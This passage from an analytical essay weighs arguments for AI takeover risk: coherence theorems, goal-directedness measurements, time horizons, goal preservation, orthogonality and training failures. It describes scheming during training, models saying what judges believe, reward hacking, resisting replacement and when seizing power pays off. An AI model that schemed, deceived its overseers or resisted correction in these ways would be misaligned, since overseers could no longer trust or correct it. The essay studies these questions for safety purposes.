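- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
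- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and would keep B when that chance is low enough.

The fruit trader exploits a failure of transitivity. To conclude that advanced AI will be a maximiser, we would need a similar trap for each of the other conditions, and a reason to think that the AI will avoid all the traps. Bales adds that this conclusion is of little use unless it helps us predict what the AI will do.

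Bales finds no such guaranteed loss for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that fears some outcome so much that it would pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, whether 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. This may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys the agent a little safety. Bales considers repairing the argument by claiming that advanced AI would also avoid this behaviour, but he doubts that it necessarily would.

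The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different condition. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems cited for the claim that anything other than an expected utility maximiser is open to sure losses, and found that none of them establishes it. Some don't mention losses. Others are about beliefs and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does mention losses, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

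Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might not prefer either. If they were indifferent, as they would be between two identical piles of cash, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they might well still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximiser.

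Such an agent can avoid this kind of money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require the second swap, and the policy rules it out, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and a dollar it turned down. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

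Defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley reads the word "theorem" too strictly. They use it more loosely, for results showing that an agent that avoids one sort of self-defeating behaviour will have one sort of consistency. That use is fair, but together these results don't show that an agent will maximise expected utility unless something rules out preferential gaps. Bales wants only to predict how an AI will behave, not to know whether it really decides by maximising expected utility, and he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. The disagreement about completeness is therefore still open, and resolving it would not solve the problem with continuity.

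Even a system that wants to become coherent may fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it prefers oranges to pears, but that its other preferences imply the opposite, so it decides that oranges and pears are equally good. Its preferences still run in a circle, because apples beat bananas, bananas equal oranges, oranges equal pears, and pears beat apples. Grace thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

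A superintelligent system could presumably make thousands of repairs and would have reason to continue until it found nothing left to fix. This reply is strongest if superhuman AI arises through rapid self-modification. If companies instead release one version after another, customer demand may shape the systems more than the pressure to be coherent does. Grace's broader complaint is that nobody has measured how strong that pressure is, or how much goal-directedness would be enough to cause a disaster.

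### Objectives that no human can achieve

Some people who accept the argument for AI risk think it doesn't require AI systems to be utility maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, however it works internally, and they ask how difficult that objective is to achieve.

A weak pseudo-agent is enough to drive a car across town. But people also want things that humanity currently can't achieve, such as preventing every disease. A system that could reliably do this would, almost by definition, have to find methods that no human had found. The robot with its list of rules couldn't do it, because nobody would know which rules to write. Competition also makes objectives harder over time. An AI system might help a political party win an election just by placing advertisements well, but once the other party has a similar system, winning means beating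 that system too.

The reply also applies to AI systems that only give advice. If people carry out the plans an AI proposes, the people and the AI together form a system that reliably achieves the objective, and the danger comes from the plans.

This seems to be the best answer to Grace's suggestion that useful goal-directedness may not be the dangerous kind. It explains why demand could keep pushing systems towards the far end of the spectrum even if customers dislike surprises. But it doesn't show that unforeseen routes are usually harmful. A system that finds a proof no mathematician could find has taken an unforeseen route without affecting anything outside mathematics. The reply is more convincing for objectives that involve the whole economy or other people's opposition, where many effective plans would include gaining money or influence. Even there, how widely a system searches for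 plans is separate from how long its goals last, so it could search very widely for ways to carry out one assignment and have no goals for the world after the assignment ends.

### How coherent are current models?

Researchers have started to measure whether AI systems have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question with the options in both orders, then tested whether a utility function could account for the answers. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with about 25% for a model that chose at random.

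Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, as inferred from their earlier choices, more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance when there are many paintings, but a model's measured preferences still often failed to predict its answer.

In these experiments the models only said what they preferred. Wang and colleagues made models work on the tasks they chose, and also found fewer circular preferences in more capable models. For choices between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and circularity was −0.67. However, some weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first or second, regardless of what it was. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models that did this most strongly, the correlation was −0.60 for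 questions, but only −0.25 for professional tasks, which could easily be chance. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise found that models' economic choices were rarely circular.

So coherence seems to rise with capability, at least in simple choices. But these studies compare different models and don't show any model finding and correcting its own inconsistencies, which is how coherence should increase according to the coherence argument. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that results of this type change with the prompt, the model and the subject, so they are not evidence of a stable utility function.

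Orderly preferences may also do little to motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured seven models' preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The resulting utility functions predicted 94.4% of the choices that weren't used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the models cared about those outcomes, they should have written better when they ranked the prize highly.

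The models did not write better for prizes they ranked highly. Judges who couldn't see the prizes preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since telling them how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when the prize was plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model will act on its preferences elsewhere. But they tested short writing tasks with imaginary prizes, and a model might treat a real opportunity differently.

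### How hard do current models try?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skills should allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm that its skills should add over random choices. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skills allow.

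Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model was capable of by testing its skills one at a time. In one test, the model only had to find the height of a block from inaccurate measurements, and could take unlimited measurements. When the same task was the first step in building a tower, every model took fewer measurements, and most built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouragement helped only somewhat.

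Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models released in 2024, which are far behind today's agents. The tests also measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model trained to be quick might have skipped a measurement because it was also pursuing speed. A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), found that an agent coped well when the researchers altered its surroundings without making the task harder, but that irrelevant features resembling goals could distract it. The models in both studies don't seem much like maximisers. But developers have strong commercial reasons to train out both carelessness and distraction, so we can't assume that superhuman systems will share these weaknesses.

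Hägele and colleagues studied how models fail by giving them the same problem at least 30 times and dividing their errors into bias and variance. A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and much of it is variance if the answer changes each time. They measured incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias.

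On science questions and programming tasks, variance made up a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, the longer attempts were less consistent, although about equally successful, so the trend wasn't only due to hard problems taking longer. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

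This measure of incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so a model can become more "incoherent" even as both kinds of error shrink. Suppose a weak model has an error of 40, of which 30 is bias and 10 is variance, and a stronger model has an error of 10, of which 4 is bias and 6 is variance. The stronger model's incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the weak model. Combining several answers to the same question also reduced the variance, and a superhuman system might have better ways to correct its own mistakes, although it can't always undo an action and try again.

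The tasks also had agreed correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues did not think that training had rewarded the models for the wrong thing. When training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would learn the wrong objective more accurately and pursue it more consistently.

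## How long must an AI system's goals last for the argument to apply?

The argument applies only to systems that last long enough to gain a great deal of power and whose goals concern results far enough ahead to make gaining it worthwhile. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday could pursue that goal with perfect consistency and still pose no threat to the long-run future.

How long a system runs, how far ahead its goals reach, and whether its goals stay the same are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A chess program might run on a server for ten years with the same goal throughout, but that goal would never extend beyond the current game. An agent that runs for one afternoon might have the goal of keeping a forest standing for a hundred years, and could spend the afternoon persuading people to protect it. A person lives for decades and plans decades ahead, but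 may want different things at forty than at twenty.

### Short-term goals

Grace objects that even a perfect utility maximiser has a reason to transform the world only if it gives enough weight to distant outcomes relative to near ones. For example, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't leave to earn money for better coaching, because their clock would run out.

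AI systems could acquire long-term goals because developers train them to, or as a side effect of other training. Grace doubts that we can count on either. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so businesses may not pay much for systems that plan that far ahead. She also thinks it is unclear whether training a system on fairly short-term goals would produce one with very long-term goals. If it doesn't, there might be many AI agents that are more intelligent than humans but plan no further ahead, and so have little use for large, long-term plans.

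Some people who accept the argument reply that humans do have goals that stretch over a century, and would build AI systems to serve them. But they put more weight on the point that a goal spanning only a few years may be dangerous enough. If a system could take over the world within a year, taking over might well be the most natural way to achieve a goal within three years. They think a takeover would probably take less than a year.

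Under this reply, the danger of short-term goals depends on how quickly a system could gain power, which is part of the control premise. Someone who expects a takeover to need decades of preparation can accept everything else in the reply and still think a three-year goal is harmless. The danger also depends on how much a takeover would help, since a system that could finish its job in a month by ordinary means has little reason to spend a year taking over first.

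On the gradual route to control, however, no system needs to plan that far ahead. Suppose a retailer replaces its AI system every year, and each system pursues only that year's revenue. If each one leaves the company richer and more dependent on AI, the next starts from a stronger position. Over several decades, humans could lose influence even though no system had a goal lasting more than a year. Grace's objection is therefore much stronger against the sudden route, where a system has to decide to take over.

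### When is it worth gaining power first?

We can make the trade-off more precise with an invented example. An agent gets one unit of whatever it wants each day. It could instead spend T days gaining power, getting nothing in the meantime, and then get k units a day. It also discounts the future by a factor g per day, so it values a unit tomorrow at g times a unit today. If both streams continue indefinitely, their values are:

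start now: 1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

gain power first: g<sup>T</sup> × k / (1 − g)

Gaining power first is better if g<sup>T</sup> × k is greater than 1. The table shows how large k has to be.

| Discount factor per day (g) | Delay that halves a result's value | Days spent gaining power (T) | k must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 days | 365 | 39 |
| 0.999 | 693 days | 365 | 1.44 |
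| 0.99 | 69 days | 30 | 1.35 |

An agent that discounts by 1% a day would spend a year gaining power only if this made it about 39 times as productive. One that discounts by 0.1% a day would do so if this made it 44% more productive. But the first agent would be just as willing as the second if it could gain the power in a month, so an agent with short-sighted goals can still have reason to seek power if it can get it quickly.

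Some goals have a deadline instead. Suppose the agent doesn't discount but cares only about the next three years. If it spends the first year gaining power, it has two years left at the higher rate, so gaining power is the better plan if 2k is greater than 3, or k is above 1.5. If the deadline is 18 months away, k has to be above 3. If it is ten months away, spending a year gaining power can't help, however large k is, because the deadline passes before the year is over.

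The example leaves out the risk of getting caught. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and people switch the agent off for good if it fails, the condition becomes p × g<sup>T</sup> × k > 1. For the patient agent in the table, a 10% chance of success raises the threshold for k from 1.44 to about 14. People can therefore make a takeover unattractive by making it likely to fail, even without changing the system's goals.

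The discount factor can also represent the chance that a system won't be there to carry out its plan. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each day of replacing its system with one that wants something else. Even a perfectly patient system should then treat g as 0.99. Frequent replacement makes long plans less attractive, but it also gives the system a reason to prevent its replacement if it can do so easily.

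An agent can have a reason to survive without having enough reason to try. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. For instance, a system might want to raise revenue and also want its managers to decide when it stops. Resisting replacement would help it raise revenue but defeat its other goal. We can't tell whether it would resist without knowing how much it cares about each goal.

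### Would a rational agent keep its goals?

A long plan is also pointless if the agent will abandon its goal before the plan is complete. The standard view is that capable agents will try to prevent this. *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Häggström's paperclip maximiser normally keeps its goal for this reason.

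*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a stronger version for an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function. Such an agent will never choose an action that it predicts will alter that function, because it would then stop maximising the same thing. "Never" is too strong, since even the paperclip maximiser would change its goal if doing so would save paperclips from a threat. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, also finds that rational choice favours preserving one's desires, even when those desires are random.

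Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the standard view. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). People who expect AI systems to preserve their goals usually rely on means-rationality alone, because they want their prediction to hold whatever the goals are. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a means to any goal it has. Before it drops the goal, it hasn't yet failed, and afterwards the unachieved goal is no longer its goal.

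The most detailed replies are in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic adapts an example in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall and never finish it, but she doesn't press the button. According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational, because she works toward her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second.

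The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows her choice will prevent it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself, because then you no longer have the goal when you fail to achieve it. The critic answers that neglecting a necessary means makes someone irrational whether or not they still have the goal when they fail, and that Marian neglects one on the first day.

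The critic seems to have the stronger argument if wanting the wall to be blue means wanting it to be blue tomorrow, whatever one wants by then. If Marian sold her only ladder on the first day, we would say she made a mistake that day, even though it caused trouble only on the second. It isn't obvious why giving up the goal should be different.

One defense of the exception is that means-rationality might require only that our ends and means fit together, in which case we can restore the fit by changing either. Someone who intends to run a marathon but refuses to train can start training or give up the marathon. But this defense doesn't help someone who still wants to run the marathon when choosing.

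Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a person who keeps putting off writing a book may never write it, even if no single day's delay is a mistake. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be rational at every moment but still irrational over the two days. Andreou's article isn't about AI or the timing problem, but the point applies to both.

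### How does the agent score its future?

Much of the dispute is about which goal an agent uses to judge a future in which its goals have changed. Suppose an agent can make ten of whatever it wants on each of two days. Today it wants paperclips, and tonight it can either keep that goal or switch to wanting cakes.

| How the agent scores the two days | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
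| By today's goal on both days | 20 | 10 |
| By whichever goal it has on each day | 20 | 20 |
| By today's results only | 10 | 10 |

An agent has a reason to keep today's goal only if it scores both days by that goal. If it instead scores each day by the goal it has that day, it is indifferent to the switch and would readily adopt a goal that is trivially easy to achieve, such as wanting the sky to be up. One commenter cites a paper by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, which concluded that agents resist changes to their goals if they evaluate the future by their current goal.

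Southan denies that the timing argument relies on short-sighted agents. An agent could think about tomorrow, expect not to want paperclips then, and conclude that a lack of paperclips won't matter. Southan claims only that AI systems could drop their goals without being instrumentally irrational, not that they will.

That is much narrower than the claim that AI systems' goals will be unstable. Another participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by the values those systems have now, because humans roughly do so, current AI systems seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible. But it is a prediction about the systems people are likely to build, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would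 hold for almost any superintelligence, however unlike humans.

A company such as a retailer wants a system that keeps working towards its objective through distractions and setbacks, but also accepts a new objective when the company changes its mind. Training could produce both habits, just as a good employee is persistent but willing to take new instructions. Thorstad notes that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest, so even if keeping a goal would help a system achieve it, the system might still let people change it.

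An AI system whose goals change wouldn't necessarily be safe. Its goals could drift away from good ones as well as from bad ones, and a series of different goals could each give it a reason to gather resources. A takeover would require stable goals only for as long as the takeover lasts, though a system that keeps its goals for centuries raises the further problem of lock-in.

### How long can current systems stay on task?

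The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the time a person needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

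Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The later estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model.

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take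 a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

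A week-long time horizon shows that an agent can keep working towards an objective through many steps that depend on one another, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. It measures difficulty in human time, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent with a week-long horizon needn't run for a week. The horizon also doesn't show that the agent cares about anything a week away.

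Gaining power over a year would also involve much that these tasks leave out, since they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers find it harder to train models where success is vague or slow to appear. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A plan to outmanoeuvre governments and companies would depend heavily on this kind of judgement and offer few chances to practise it.

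METR's tasks are also self-contained, so they don't test whether an agent would return to an old aim in a later session. A company can save an agent's notes and give them to the next session, so the agent could continue a project for months. The aim is then in a file that people can read and edit. Goals that come from training are harder to inspect, and they persist without any memory because every session starts from the same trained model. The dislike of tedious work that Wang and colleagues measured would carry over in this way.

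## Why would an AI system's goals conflict with human wellbeing?

Most developers want AI systems that benefit people, or at least don't harm them, so anyone who accepts the bad-goals premise has to explain how developers would end up with harmful ones. The usual explanation is that intelligent systems don't automatically have good goals, so developers have to instill them through training, which is unreliable.

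### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

According to the orthogonality thesis, minds that combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal are possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

He draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone can believe that giving to charity is good and still give nothing, unless they also want to do good. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about ethics, without gaining a new goal. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them. A machine could have another desire strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or it could be extremely intelligent without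 ever forming them.

None of this tells us which goals are likely. A baker could put almost anything in a loaf of bread, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the ingredients of most loaves are random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Almost any goal could go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be unfriendly.
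- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a friendly AI would be a fluke.

Bostrom's arguments support only the first claim, and he adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. But in an informal poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. The poll was small and ambiguously worded, but the confusion matters because only the third claim would make bad goals nearly certain.

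The post also lists reasons capable systems might tend to have acceptable goals. The simplest is that nearly all developers want them to. If acceptable goals are about as easy to produce as any others, most systems will have them. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That looks less obvious now that companies start by training their systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

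### Would greater intelligence bring moral insight?

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that its goals were bad. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) point out that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that moral abilities and other abilities develop together. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have other cognitive deficits. If he is right, it might be hard to build a system that is excellent at everything except ethics.

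Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as independent of goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and not care about doing what they recommend. Like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, it might also have no motive to revise its goals.

Humans do revise their goals, so Dung needs to explain why AI systems would be different. He suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. This seems weak, because people sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. His other suggestion, which draws on reinforcement learning, is more convincing. Developers choose a reward function, which scores what the system does, and adjust the system to score higher. They can train a system to excel at almost any reward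 function, even a pointless one. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collects points. Being skilled doesn't make such a system pursue something better. Dung leaves open whether developers could also produce very broad abilities with any reward function.

Another argument comes from metaethics, the study of what morality is. According to Häggström, an AI system's moral insight would protect us only if the system could discover moral truths and three views are all true: moral realism (there are objective moral truths), cognitivism (moral claims express beliefs, which can be true or false) and internalism (anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it).

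In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

Even specialists who hold both views needn't expect a superintelligence to act morally. Dung argues that internalism doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

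Even an AI with moral insight might not serve our interests. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives AI and human values a "decent chance" of aligning if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. But an AI that followed those truths would do so whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would depart from our values wherever they are mistaken.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

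If intelligence doesn't supply good goals, training has to. There are three main ways it could fail.

**The reward is wrong.** Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy objective, something measurable that usually goes with it. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

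These mistakes are easy to spot, but others are harder. In the Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky considers a system that answers questions and a person who rewards the answers that seem right. Suppose there are 100 questions and the person is mistaken about five of them.

| What the system does | Approved when the judge is right | Approved when the judge is wrong | Total |
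|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95 |
| Says what the judge will believe | 95 of 95 | 5 of 5 | 100 |

The judge wants the system to be honest, but the training rewards it for saying what the judge believes. With a better judge, these would differ less, but they would still differ wherever the judge was mistaken. If the judge catches the system lying and penalises it, the system might learn not to lie, or to lie only when the judge won't notice.

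**The reward is right, but the system learns a different goal.** This is called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. This did little harm when keys were scarce, since each key opened a chest. But when keys were plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. Both goals had earned high scores in training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the scores which one the agent had learned.

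**The system behaves well only because it is in training.** Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this "scheming" when the system does it to gain power later. It could happen as follows:

1. The system comes to understand that it is in training, and how the training works.
2. It has a goal that extends beyond the current training task. The goal could be left over from earlier training, like the agent's interest in keys.
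3. It works out that if it pursues this goal openly, its developers will change the goal or refuse to release the system.
4. It therefore behaves as they want, and scores well, until it has enough power to stop.

We would then learn very little from good test results, because a schemer does well on tests for the same reason it does well in training. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and was trained by ordinary methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

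He also gives reasons why scheming might not happen. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals even while it behaves well, which would defeat the purpose of scheming. Planning a deception takes extra reasoning, which might lower the schemer's training scores. And before a system understands its situation, training penalises any harmful goal that lowers its reward.

The first step no longer looks speculative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that leading systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. But a system that behaves differently when tested doesn't necessarily have a secret plan, and the second and third steps need separate evidence.

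### Are most possible goals bad?

The counting argument is one reason to expect scheming. A system that behaves well sincerely needs a fairly specific goal, such as helping its users. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since a goal involving paperclips, sand or prime numbers would give it the same reason to behave well in training. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to sincerity, and if nothing else favours sincerity, training will probably produce a schemer. A broader version of the argument leaves out scheming and claims that most goals that fit the training data are bad for us.

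Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody. Suppose we train a neural network to add two four-digit numbers by showing it 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to get all 992 examples right and answer everything else arbitrarily is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times. Nearly all of these get nearly every other problem wrong. If we reasoned by counting, we would expect the network to memorise the examples and fail at addition, but networks trained this way learn to add.

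Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fail in this way by rewarding networks for doing badly on problems outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Many were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't reach them. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating every possible outcome as equally likely is a mistake, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

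*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the same mistake with an old puzzle about a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. The chance that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. It is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random radius and then a random point on it for the line's middle, and 1/4 if you choose the middle at random from anywhere in the circle. Likewise, we can't say what a "random" goal would be until we know how training selects goals.

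Defenders reply that they never meant to count every outcome equally. They would give simple patterns more weight, because more of a network's possible settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones. A weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. But some defenders think it also predicts bad goals, because human values are complicated and many simpler goals would do just as well in training.

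This reply answers the parody, but it makes the likelihood of training producing each goal matter more than the number of possible harmful goals. Whether training favours harmful goals depends on the details of the training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to collect it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new games.

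Belrose and Pope's 0.1% still seems too confident. Addition problems and video games show that networks usually extend a pattern sensibly to new cases. They are much weaker evidence about systems that can distinguish training from real use, because behaving well in training and badly afterwards is also a pattern that fits the data. One defender of the counting argument concedes that it provides negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme, but thinks it applies to those that can. So the success of ordinary machine learning is evidence against the counting argument, but that evidence comes mostly from systems that can't scheme.

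### Would a system that understands morality misread its instructions?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks this story reflects an earlier expectation that people would have to write an AI's goals as simple formulas. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded request.

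Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and this would cause needless harm. He expects broadly trained systems to also avoid the key-collecting mistake, since any current language model can explain why it is a mistake.

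He accepts that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it isn't going to overthrow anyone for the sake of tea. For the argument to work, the system has to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that disempowerment seems a price worth paying. Thorstad argues that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to this. (How large an error we could tolerate is a separate question.)

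The usual reply is that a system can understand values without having them. A con artist, for example, understands honesty very well. In the example with the judge, a system also has to understand what people value to tell them what they want to hear, so understanding helps the dishonest system at least as much as the honest one. Thorstad's test also shows what GPT-4o says it would do, and a system with real power might act differently. Rendall and colleagues point to systems that have already knowingly broken rules to get reward.

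Thorstad's objection succeeds against stories like Russell's, in which a brilliant machine takes a careless request literally. It also makes the developers' task look easier. If a model already has a detailed concept of human wellbeing, training only has to make the model care about it. But the model also has a detailed concept of what its judges will approve of, and training has to make it care about wellbeing rather than their approval.

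### What experiments have found

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce systems with alien preferences, and support this with an analogy to evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to their book, argues that they offer no theory that data could refute. But researchers can test narrower claims about how training affects a model's values, and some results have been surprising.

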